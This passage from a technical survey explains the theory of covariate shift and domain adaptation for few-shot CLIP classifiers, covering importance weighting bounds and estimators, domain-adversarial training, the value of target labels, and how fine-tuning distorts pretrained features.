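Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), prove that the mean squared weight does limit what weighting can achieve. For a classifier fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than $M$, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

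$$R_Q(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted average loss on the labelled examples. The square-root term depends on the data only through $n/\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$, which is the effective sample size. With 160 images and the cloud weights, the true target error could exceed the weighted estimate by 31 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 21 points if every weight were one.

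Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error. If the set of candidate classifiers includes one that is always wrong and the weights vary enough, then with probability at least a fixed constant, the weighted estimate for some candidate is off by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1)/4n}$. The constant is under 1%, so the theorem confirms that the error depends on the weights but doesn't show that errors this large are common.

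Importance weights have no maximum when the training and test distributions are bell curves that differ only in their means, so the bound above does not apply. Cortes and colleagues give another bound that requires only a finite mean squared weight, but it shrinks more slowly with the number of examples $n$, as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Halving this bound takes more than six times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the first.

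The mean squared importance weight can be infinite. If the source and target distributions are both Gaussian, this happens when the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 times the target's. In a two-dimensional classification experiment by Cortes and colleagues, weighting worked when this ratio of standard deviations was 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples.

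In another of their examples, the source is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the target has the same centre but a standard deviation of 10. A source example at the centre has a weight of 0.1. Only about one source example in 1,000 lies more than 3.3 from the centre, but each of these has a weight of at least 22, over 200 times as large. The fitted model then depends mostly on the labels of those few distant examples.

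### Estimating the weights without the densities

The user does not know $p(x)$ or $q(x)$, and has only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Estimating each density separately and dividing works badly in high dimensions. Small errors in the denominator become large errors in the ratio. Feng and Tian also point out that the ratio can be much simpler than either density. For example, if only brightness changes between source and target, and it is independent of everything else in the images, the ratio depends on brightness alone. Several methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

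Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the source averages equal the target averages. In the line example, the mean of $x$ is 1/2 in the source and 2/3 in the target, and the weights $2x$ remove this difference. But so do the weights $\tfrac13+2x^2$, which means that matching the mean alone does not determine the weights. The method therefore matches the averages of a very large set of features $\Phi(x)$, defined implicitly by a similarity function called a kernel. It minimises

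$$\Big\|\frac1{n_P}\sum_i w_i\,\Phi(x_i)-\frac1{n_Q}\sum_j\Phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2$$

over weights between 0 and a cap $B$ whose average is close to one. Here $x_i$ are the $n_P$ source inputs and $x'_j$ the $n_Q$ target inputs. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, only the true ratio makes all the averages match.

KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, models the weight as a sum of bumps centred on target inputs, $\hat w(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l\varphi_l(x)$ with $\alpha_l\ge0$. It chooses the heights $\alpha_l$ to maximise $\sum_j\log\hat w(x'_j)$, which makes the weights large near the target inputs $x'_j$. The weights can't grow without limit because $\hat w$ must average one over the source inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Sugiyama, Nakajima et al., 2007), which introduced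 KLIEP, chooses the width of the bumps by testing the estimate on held-out target inputs, so it uses no labelled data for this step.

The third method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Bayes' rule turns its probabilities into weights:

$$w(x)=\frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}.$$

With 160 source images and 1,600 target images, an image that the classifier assigns a 95% probability of coming from the target has a weight of $0.1\times19=1.9$. At 99% the weight is 9.9, and at 99.9% it is 99.9. A small error in a probability near 1 can therefore change the weight tenfold, so the method requires a well-calibrated classifier.

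Sugiyama and colleagues compared these methods on nine regression and classification datasets with 7 to 21 input features. They used 100 labelled source examples and 500 unlabelled target inputs, and created the shift by selecting target examples according to one feature. The table gives the average test error relative to a model trained without importance weights.

| Weights from | Relative error |
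|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, kernel width 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Kernel mean matching, kernel width 1 | 1.20 |
| Source-target classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 |

The best method reduced the error by only 6%, and several did worse than using no weights. The conditions were fairly favorable to weighting, because the selection acted on a single feature and there were more target inputs than source examples. Results also varied a lot between repetitions, so the ranking of the methods is less informative than the small size of the gain.

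### Weighted cross-validation

Importance weights can also be applied partially. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) uses $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda=0$ gives equal weights and $\lambda=1$ gives the full importance weights. Values in between give less variance but more bias than full weighting, and the user has to choose $\lambda$.

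Ordinary cross-validation is the wrong way to choose it. The average loss on the held-out labelled data estimates the source risk, so this method favours settings that do well on the source. Multiplying each held-out loss by $w(x)$ makes the average an estimate of the target risk, by the weighting identity. If the user holds out one example at a time, the expected value of this estimate is exactly the target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof works for any loss, model and training method, but assumes that the true weights are known.

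In their main illustration, the researchers fitted a line to a curved function using 150 source examples, with target inputs concentrated at the edge of the source inputs. They chose $\lambda$ from eleven values and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Choosing $\lambda$ by the test error itself would have given 0.069. When they estimated both densities from data, including 100 unlabelled target inputs, the errors were only slightly larger.

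This gain is striking because the mean squared weight in the example is about 15, which reduces the 150 examples to an effective sample size of only about 10. It probably helps that the model is a line with two parameters and that the input has one dimension. With 512 shifted features, the EuroSAT sample would have an effective size of about one image for choosing the settings of a much larger model.

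### Combining weights with a second model

Doubly robust estimation supplements uncertain weights with a preliminary model of the labels. It first fits a pilot model $\hat f_0$ and uses its predictions as provisional labels for the target inputs. It then uses the true source labels, with estimated weights $\hat w$, to correct the pilot's mistakes. For squared error, the new model $f$ minimises

$$\frac1{n_Q}\sum_j\big(\hat f_0(x'_j)-f(x'_j)\big)^2+\frac1{n_P}\sum_i\hat w(x_i)\Big[\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2-\big(\hat f_0(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

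If the weights are correct, the two terms containing $\hat f_0$ cancel on average, leaving the ordinary weighted risk. If instead the pilot predicts the true mean label at every input, the bracket contains on average only label noise, which does not depend on $f$. Wrong weights then do no harm on average, because the first term already trains $f$ towards the right answers. The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the weights or the pilot is accurate.

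Earlier work had shown this only for samples that grow without limit. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, a paper from November 2025, prove bounds for finite samples. In their first theorem, $f$'s excess squared error on the target is at most

$$4\,\|\hat w-w\|\cdot\|\hat f_0-f^*\|$$

plus terms that shrink with the sample sizes and depend on how complex the model class is. Here $f^*$ is the true mean label, and the norms are root-mean-square errors over the source. The two errors multiply, so halving both cuts this term to a quarter. In their second theorem, for models with a fixed number of parameters, the excess error shrinks as $1/n$ for large enough samples, however poor the pilot and the estimated weights are.

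Both theorems assume that the model class contains the true function $f^*$. When it does, Shimodaira showed that equal weights are best for large samples, and Feng and Tian cite a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that gives a similar $1/n$ rate for ordinary maximum likelihood. The new guarantees therefore apply where weights are least needed, and they do not cover the straight line fitted to $x^2$.

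The first theorem also gives no useful bound for few-shot samples. If all labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4. If the estimated weights also never exceed 2, then with 160 source examples and 95% confidence, one of the bound's sample-size terms alone is about 8, twice the largest possible error.

### Why weights fade in large networks

When a network is flexible enough to fit every training example, weights no longer determine which training examples it gets wrong. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the weights still affect predictions in this case. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 images of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network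 classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The form of the loss suggests why. Let $s$ be the score by which a two-class classifier favours the correct label. For large $s$, the log loss is close to $e^{-s}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

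$$w\,e^{-s}=e^{-(s-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the score by $\log 256\approx5.5$, which matters a lot when scores are around 1. But once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss by scaling up all its scores, and when they reach the hundreds, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. For linear classifiers, earlier theory shows that the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. The weights don't change that boundary, because it depends on where the examples lie.

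This explanation fits what Byrd and Lipton found when they varied the training method. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the scores from growing, restored some of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, also restored some of the effect, but they could not determine why. With L2 regularisation, the influence of the importance weights depends on the strength of the penalty, so correct importance weights no longer guarantee the right amount of correction.

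Their experiments weight examples by class, which corrects for label shift. The argument about scores also applies to weights that depend on the input, as long as the weights are positive and finite.

Later work mostly accepts the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) derives it formally from gradient descent's bias towards large margins. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), this analysis also covers training that stops after a finite number of steps, where weights can still improve generalisation through their effect on the margin and by balancing source and target. Since all real training is finite, weights may still help in a large network, but their effect depends on when training stops. The survey also describes importance tempering, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022 as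 an alternative for large networks. It varies the temperature of the scores between groups of examples instead of weighting their losses. The effect of scaling a score grows with the score, so it does not fade in the way the effect of a loss weight does.

Importance weights can lose their effect even when the user trains only a linear probe on CLIP features. A 16-shot EuroSAT sample has 160 images, and a linear classifier in 512 dimensions can fit any labelling of them if they are in general position. The weights will therefore affect the classifier less as training continues, unless the user regularises or stops early.

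### What stands in the way for CLIP

Importance weighting could in principle address either of the two gaps in few-shot adaptation. The first obstacle to correcting the gap between the pre-training data and the target is that OpenAI's data are not public. The weights could be estimated using a public dataset such as LAION, but only for models trained on it.

Access to the pre-training data would not be enough. The identity multiplies each example's loss by its weight, but CLIP's training loss compares every pair with all the others in its batch, so one weight per image does not give the target risk. The pairs also have captions instead of class labels. In the earlier example, where satellite images are 0.1% of the pre-training data, the mean squared weight is at least 1,000, so 400 million pairs would have an effective sample size of at most 400,000. Weighting would also discard all the other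 images, and CLIP would lose the broad training that makes it worth adapting.

The gap between the adaptation sample and the target looks more manageable, because the user has the labelled images and can collect unlabelled ones from the setting of use, though the estimators need many unlabelled images. Sugiyama and colleagues designed KLIEP for cases with few training examples and a very large number of target inputs. With 160 source images and 300 target images in 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly even if both come from the same distribution. Without regularisation, its estimated probability that each labelled image belongs to the source approaches one, and all their weights go to zero. More target images would fix this, but they would not increase the small effective sample size, which depends on the number of labelled images and the size of the shift.

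Partial overlap between source and target makes the density ratio infinite for some target images. Feng and Tian describe this as "not fixable in general". Suppose the labelled source images are all photographs, while the target images are 70% photographs and 30% sketches. A classifier that gets 5% of photographs and 60% of sketches wrong has a target error of 21.5%. A weighted average over the source would give 3.5%, or 5% after rescaling the weights to average one. Both estimates are too low because they leave out the sketches, which cause most of the errors.

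Weighting is most practical when a CLIP user knows what has changed and can measure it. In the cloud example, the user needs only the share of cloudy images in the source and the target, and the 160 labelled images still have an effective sample size of 80. These simple weights assume that cloudy images are otherwise alike in the source and target, and that clear images are too. If the cloudy target images also come from a different season or show a different mix of crops, the weights do not correct that part of the shift.

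## Domain adaptation: error bounds, aligned features and the value of target labels

Importance weights cannot correct for inputs that the source never produces, such as sketches when all the labelled images are photographs. Yet a classifier fitted to photographs sometimes works on sketches. Domain adaptation theory is an attempt to establish when this happens by bounding the target error of a classifier trained on source data. A "domain" is a distribution of inputs and a rule for labelling them. We first assume that the source is the distribution of the adaptation sample and that the user also has unlabelled images from the target.

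### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider two classes and a fixed set $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on CLIP's image features. They prove that the error rates of every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfy

$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+D+\lambda.$$

$R_Q(h)$ is the target error and $R_P(h)$ the source error. $D$ measures how much the input distributions differ, counting only differences that matter to classifiers in $\mathcal H$:

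$$D=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h(x)\ne h'(x))-Q(h(x)\ne h'(x))\big|.$$

It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. The last term, $\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)]$, is the joint error of the best single classifier for both domains.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier, $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong on a target input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+Q(h\ne h^*)$. The rates of disagreement in the target and the source differ by at most $D$. In the source, $h$ and $h^*$ disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P(h\ne h^*)\le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

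A user can estimate the source error from held-out labelled source images, and $D$ by training a classifier to separate unlabelled source and target images, like the one for estimating importance weights. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of source images and 20% of target images, the region it labels as target holds 10% of the source and 80% of the target, a difference of 0.7. Strictly, computing $D$ requires searching all regions where two classifiers from $\mathcal H$ disagree, and finding even the best linear separator is computationally intractable in general. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use an ordinary linear classifier in their experiments, which can only understate the divergence between their samples.

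Sampling error makes the estimate worse. With $m$ unlabelled images from each domain, the theorem adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the bound, which then holds with probability $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 512 features, $d=513$, and at 95% confidence this term alone exceeds 1 until the user has over 200,000 images from each domain. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at K-shot sizes.

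$\lambda$ depends on the target labels, so it cannot be estimated from unlabelled images alone, however many there are. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a user with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

Covariate shift does not guarantee a small $\lambda$ either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 exactly when $x$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If $\mathcal H$ contains all intervals, one of them classifies every point correctly and $\lambda=0$. If $\mathcal H$ contains only single thresholds, the best threshold misclassifies half of one domain and $\lambda=0.5$, even though the labelling rule is the same in both domains.

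Zhao and colleagues prove another bound, which replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This difference is zero under covariate shift. But where the supports do not match, it depends on which rules are used to describe the labels, the difficulty that Chen and Xia identified. In the example above, Zhao and colleagues describe the source rule as "1 above −0.5" and the target rule as "1 below 1.5", and get a difference of 0.5. The interval rule fits both domains just as well and gives a difference of 0. Chen and Xia's bound avoids this problem by using their transport-based measure of concept shift.

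Even when a user knows all three terms, the bound can be far above the true target error. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label changes at 0.5. A threshold with a source error of 1% has a target error of 2%. Here $\lambda=0$, but $D=0.5$ because the interval from 0 to 1 holds half of the source and all of the target. The bound on the target error is therefore 51%.

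### Training features that hide the domain

A user can change the features that a network computes from the images, though not the distribution of the images themselves. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, $D$ is zero for every set of classifiers on those features, and only the source error and $\lambda$ remain in the bound.

Domain-adversarial training aims for such features. Ganin and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), in 2016. It trains a feature network $g$ and a classifier $h$ together with a discriminator $d$, a second network that tries to tell from the features whether an image comes from the source or the target. The objective is

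$$\min_{g,h}\max_d\;L_{\text{label}}(h\circ g)-\mu\,L_{\text{domain}}(d\circ g).$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the classification loss on labelled source images, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the discriminator's loss on images from both domains, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. Each training step updates the discriminator to reduce its loss. The sign of this loss's gradient is reversed before it reaches the feature network, so the network is updated to increase the discriminator's loss while reducing the classification loss. If the discriminator ends up no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the features of the two domains.

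The method reduces the source error and $D$ but does not control $\lambda$. This is safe only if $\lambda$ stays small, and $\lambda$ can rise as the features change because it is now defined over classifiers that use those features.

Zhao and colleagues' interval example shows that aligning features can make a perfect source classifier wrong on every target input. Let $g$ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can do better than chance. But the label is 1 for source features above 0.5 and for target features below 0.5. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates always sum to 1. The alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and without target labels the user can't detect this from the training losses.

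### When the class rates differ

In that example, both classes are equally common in both domains, so alignment could have worked with a better choice of $g$. When the class rates differ, alignment leads to errors for any choice of $g$.

Suppose class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both. A classifier that sees only the features then predicts class 1 equally often in both domains. Call this share $s$. The share of predictions of class 1 can differ from the true share of class 1 only through mistakes, so the source error is at least $|s-0.5|$ and the target error is at least $|s-0.9|$. Therefore

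$$R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\ge|s-0.5|+|0.9-s|\ge0.4.$$

Suppose class 1 is forest, class 0 is pasture, and the original images are clear enough for one classifier to label them all correctly in both domains. Both error rates can then be zero without alignment. After alignment, a classifier that is perfect in the source labels half of the target images as pasture. Only 10 in every 100 target images are pasture, so at least 40 in every 100 must be forest images with pasture-like features. The proof bounds only the sum of the two error rates, but training keeps the source error low, so the mistakes occur mainly in the target.

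With more than two classes, the same argument gives a lower bound of $\tfrac12\sum_y|q(y)-p(y)|$ on the sum of the two error rates. Class imbalance in the target is a particular problem for K-shot users, because their labelled images are balanced by design. Suppose the labelled sample has ten balanced classes, but one class makes up half of the target images and the other nine are equally common. Under perfect alignment, the two error rates again sum to at least 0.4.

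Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(p_Y,q_Y)-d_{JS}(p_Z,q_Z)\big)^2.$$

The bound applies when the class rates differ at least as much as the features do. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $p_Y$ and $q_Y$ are the class rates in the two domains, and $p_Z$ and $q_Z$ are the feature distributions. With rates of 50% and 90% and perfect alignment, this bound is only about 0.07, so the short proof gives a much stronger result for this case. This bound also guarantees a larger error when the features of the two domains are closer.

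When the class rates are equal in both domains, Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is zero, even for their own example with a joint error of 1. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) proves a bound that remains informative in this case because it depends on how much the two domains' labelling rules disagree on the features.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class rates. On all four source-target pairs they tried, target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence that class rates caused the decline, since alignment can also swap classes whose rates are equal, as in the interval example. A user without target labels would not know when to stop training.

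*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the combination of aligned features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class rates differ. It instead proposes matching the features within each class. If the user also weights source forest images by 1.8 and pasture images by 0.2, the source becomes 90% forest, like the target, and alignment no longer forces any error. To set these weights, the user has to know or estimate the target's class rates, which brings back the difficulty of telling label shift from covariate shift.

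### How much a target label is worth

Now suppose that the few labelled images come from the target itself, and that the source is a larger labelled dataset from somewhere else. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a classifier that minimises a weighted average of the two error rates, with weight $\alpha$ on the target sample and $1-\alpha$ on the source sample. More weight on the source reduces random error because there are more examples, but it adds bias of up to $D+\lambda$. They derive a bound on the target error and find the $\alpha$ that minimises it. Once the number of target labels reaches about

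$$\frac{d}{(D+\lambda)^2},$$

leaving aside the sampling error in $D$, the best choice is to ignore the source completely, however large it is. With $d=1{,}601$ and a total divergence of 0.715, this takes about 3,130 target labels.

They tested the idea on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods as the source. The bound was far too loose to predict the actual error, but the $\alpha$ that minimised it also gave a low test error in each comparison. They ignored $\lambda$, which is reasonable for reviews because words of praise and complaint are much the same for every product.

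The threshold still comes from minimising an upper bound, so it does not prove that source data become useless there. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example with inputs between 0 and 2, source data alone bring the target error to zero, although $D$ is 0.5. Determining when source data stop helping requires the minimax error, which is the lowest error that any method can guarantee.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, work it out for two classes under covariate shift, with $n_P$ labelled source examples and $n_Q$ labelled target examples. Their main idea is to ask how thinly the source covers the neighbourhood of a typical target input. Let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around a target input $x$, with distances scaled so that the whole input space has diameter 1. The transfer exponent $\gamma$ is the smallest number for which

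$$P(B(x,r))\ge C\,r^{\gamma}\,Q(B(x,r))$$

holds for some constant $C>0$ at all typical target inputs and all radii. If the importance weights have a maximum, $\gamma=0$. If the target occupies a surface with $k$ fewer dimensions than the source, $\gamma=k$, even though importance weights do not exist in that case. If part of the target lies outside the source's support, $\gamma=\infty$.

Up to constant factors, the lowest guaranteed excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible classifier, is

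$$\Big(n_P^{\,d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}+n_Q\Big)^{-(\beta+1)/d_0},\qquad d_0=2+\frac d\alpha.$$

This version applies to target distributions spread fairly evenly over their support. Here $d$ is the dimension of the target inputs and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly $p(y\mid x)$ varies. A larger $\beta$ means fewer target inputs are nearly ambiguous.

The formula converts the number of source examples into an equivalent number of target examples. With $d=2$, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=4$, the exponent on $n_P$ is one half, so 10,000 source examples count as about 100 target examples. If $\beta=1$, adding ten target labels barely reduces the guaranteed error, while adding 1,000 cuts it by about 70%. Doubling the source data after that would cut it by only 2% more. Source data help little once $n_Q$ is well above $n_P^{d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}$. At $\gamma=0$ each source example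 counts as one target example, and at $\gamma=\infty$ the whole source sample counts as about one.

The lower limit on the error holds even when the user knows both input distributions exactly, so neither more unlabelled images nor perfect importance weights can improve the rate. Unlabelled images can still help the user decide which images to label. Kpotufe and Martinet extend a procedure by Berlind and Urner that finds the $2k$ nearest neighbours of each target image among all the images, and selects the target image for labelling if fewer than $k$ of those neighbours are labelled. It selects few or no images if the source already covers the target well, and it comes close to the best rate without requiring $\gamma$ to be known.

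These rates are slow for CLIP features. If the features vary in 20 dimensions and $\alpha=\beta=1$, halving the error requires about 2,000 times as many target labels. This is because the theory allows any smooth relation between inputs and labels, so a labelled image gives information only about images near it.

Hanneke and Kpotufe assume instead that the user chooses from a fixed set $\mathcal H$ with VC dimension $d$, and that the same member of $\mathcal H$ is best in both domains. Apart from this, $p(y\mid x)$ may change. Write $\mathcal E_P(h)$ and $\mathcal E_Q(h)$ for the source and target error of $h$ in excess of the best classifier in $\mathcal H$. Their transfer exponent $\rho$ is the smallest number for which

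$$\mathcal E_Q(h)^\rho\le C\,\mathcal E_P(h)$$

for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$. With $C=1$, an excess source error of 1% allows an excess target error of 1% if $\rho=1$, and of 10% if $\rho=2$. The best rate that any method can guarantee is, up to constants,

$$\min\left\{\Big(\frac{d}{n_P}\Big)^{1/((2-\beta_P)\rho)},\ \Big(\frac{d}{n_Q}\Big)^{1/(2-\beta_Q)}\right\},$$

where $\beta_P$ and $\beta_Q$ lie between 0 and 1 and are larger when the labels are less noisy.

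Because of the minimum, training on only the more informative sample loses at most a constant factor. Suppose the labels are almost free of noise, so that both $\beta$s are close to 1, and let $d=10$ and $\rho=2$. Then 100,000 source examples give a rate of 0.01, which the target sample matches at about 1,000 labels. The rate depends only on the source sample below that number of labels and only on the target sample above it.

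The user usually does not know which sample is better, and choosing between the two classifiers on held-out target data can waste much of what a large source sample offers. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead consider only classifiers with close to the lowest source error, and pick the one with the lowest target error. This method reaches the best rate without knowledge of $\rho$, but it assumes that $\mathcal H$ is given. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that if the user must also choose how complex a model to use, in some situations no procedure reaches the rate possible with knowledge of the distributions, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

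The two theories can lead to opposite conclusions about whether labelled photographs help with sketches. If the supports do not overlap, $\gamma=\infty$ and labelled photographs barely help, but $\rho$ can still be 1. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of source and target inputs on two concentric spheres of different sizes. A flat boundary through the centre divides both spheres in the same way, so a classifier learned on one is equally accurate on the other. Whether labelled photographs help with sketches thus depends on whether one simple boundary in CLIP's feature space separates the classes in both, and the user needs at least some labelled sketches to check.

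### Can more pre-training reduce the number of labels?

For CLIP, the large source is the pre-training data, which have captions instead of class labels, so none of these rates applies directly. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) analyses how many labelled target examples it takes to adapt a given pre-trained model. Earlier theory typically bounded the error by a sum such as $m^{-a}+n^{-b}$, for $m$ pre-training examples and $n$ target examples. Increasing $m$ lowers the first term but leaves the exponent $b$ unchanged, so at any given $n$, another target label lowers the bound by the same amount regardless of $m$.

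Fukuchi and colleagues split the pre-trained model into a feature extractor $g_e$ and a head $g_h$, and insert a small trainable adapter $g_a$ between them. They assume that some adapter from a set $\mathcal G$ makes the combination $g_h(g_a(g_e(x)))$ almost equal to the true function, a property they call caulkability. Let $s$ describe how easily simple functions can approximate the adapters in $\mathcal G$, with larger values for easier sets, and let $a\le1$ describe the smoothness of the head. For a numerical target, they prove that the expected squared error is at most

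$$C\,n^{-2as/(2as+1)}$$

times a logarithmic factor. If better pre-training makes a simpler set of adapters sufficient, $s$ rises and the error falls faster with $n$. With $a=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a squared error of 0.01 takes 10,000 target examples at $s=0.5$, 1,000 at $s=1$, and about 316 at $s=2$.

The theorem assumes its most important step, that larger pre-training sets make simpler adapters sufficient. Fukuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no pre-training method that provably does this. The assumption is plausible for CLIP on common objects, but less so on satellite images or skin lesions, where more of the same web data might add few relevant pictures. If the image encoder discards information that distinguishes two classes, no adapter applied to its output can recover it, and caulkability fails.

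Their experiments support the assumption only loosely. They compared two image networks with 26 and 68 million parameters on clip art, and two vision encoders with 86 and 303 million parameters connected to a small language model. In both comparisons, the larger network did best with a shallower adapter. But "scale" in the theorem means the number of pre-training examples, and the experiments varied the number of parameters. They also measured the depth of the best adapter, not the number of target labels it needed.

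CLIP-Adapter fits the theorem's structure best among the methods for CLIP, because it places a small network between the image encoder and the comparison with the class texts. Fukuchi and colleagues note that their result does not directly cover LoRA, which changes weights throughout the model. Prompt learning also fits the theorem poorly, since it changes the text encoder's input.

The sample sizes are also a problem. For two-class classification, the guaranteed excess error shrinks as $n^{-as/(2as+1)}$, which is always slower than $n^{-1/2}$. With 16 images of each class, $n = 32$ and $n^{-1/2}$ is already 0.18, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. The result is better evidence of how pre-training could change the need for labels than of how well any 16-shot classifier will do.

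The theorem also requires the $n$ labelled examples to come from the target distribution. More pre-training could therefore reduce the number of labelled African fields needed to adapt a land-use classifier for use in Africa, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier adapted on European fields.

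## How few-shot adaptation changes accuracy under shift

A classifier adapted on European fields can fail on African ones because it relies on attributes unrelated to land use. With only a few images per class, many such attributes separate the classes by chance. Fine-tuning can also damage features that would have worked in both places. Below, "source" again means the distribution of the adaptation sample.

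### Attributes that separate the classes by chance

Suppose every image has 512 attributes that are irrelevant to its class, such as haze or a road in one corner. Each is present in half of all images, independently of the class and of the other attributes. With two classes and $K$ labelled images of each, an attribute separates the sample perfectly if all $K$ images of one class have it and none of the other class do. This can happen in two ways, each with probability $2^{-2K}$, so the expected number of perfect separators is

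$$512\times2\times2^{-2K}=2^{10-2K}.$$

On average, 256 of the 512 attributes separate the sample at one shot, 64 at two and 4 at four. At 16 shots, the chance that any of them does is about one in four million.

A classifier that used only one of these attributes would be right half the time on new source images, so an ordinary test set would show the problem. Partial dependence on an attribute is harder to notice. For example, a classifier might label every hazy image "forest" but judge clear images correctly by their texture. If half of the hazy images show pasture, its error rate is half the share of hazy images. With haze in 5% of source images, the error rate is only 2.5%, so the classifier looks accurate. With haze in 90% of target images, the error rate rises to 45%. This is pure covariate shift, because only the share of hazy images has changed. Rare attributes separate the classes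 in small samples less often than common ones, but if all 512 attributes had a frequency of 5%, about 49 would still separate the classes at one shot.

Real image features are correlated. When irrelevant attributes are correlated with each other, the expected number that separate a sample stays the same, but the actual number is less predictable because attributes that occur together tend to separate a sample together or not at all. Correlation between irrelevant attributes and the class is a bigger problem because more images from the same source do not remove it, as in the earlier example of forests that are always dark and rough.

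Counting only perfect separators also understates the risk at 16 shots. Between three and four of the 512 attributes would still match the labels, in one direction or the other, on at least 24 of the 32 images. A linear classifier can also combine irrelevant attributes to fit all 32 labels, so starting from CLIP's class texts still matters at 16 shots.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

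The second mechanism can do harm even if the pre-trained features are perfect for both source and target. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a network with two linear layers,

$$f(x)=v^{\top}Bx,$$

where the pre-trained matrix $B$ turns an input into features and a new final layer $v$ turns the features into a prediction. Fine-tuning adjusts both layers by gradient descent on the squared error. If $e_i=y_i-v^\top Bx_i$ is the error on training example $i$, each step changes $B$ in proportion to

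$$\sum_i e_i\,v\,x_i^{\top}.$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, so that $x_i^\top u=0$, training changes the features of the training inputs but not the features $Bu$. The final layer adjusts to the changed features, and its predictions for $u$ become wrong.

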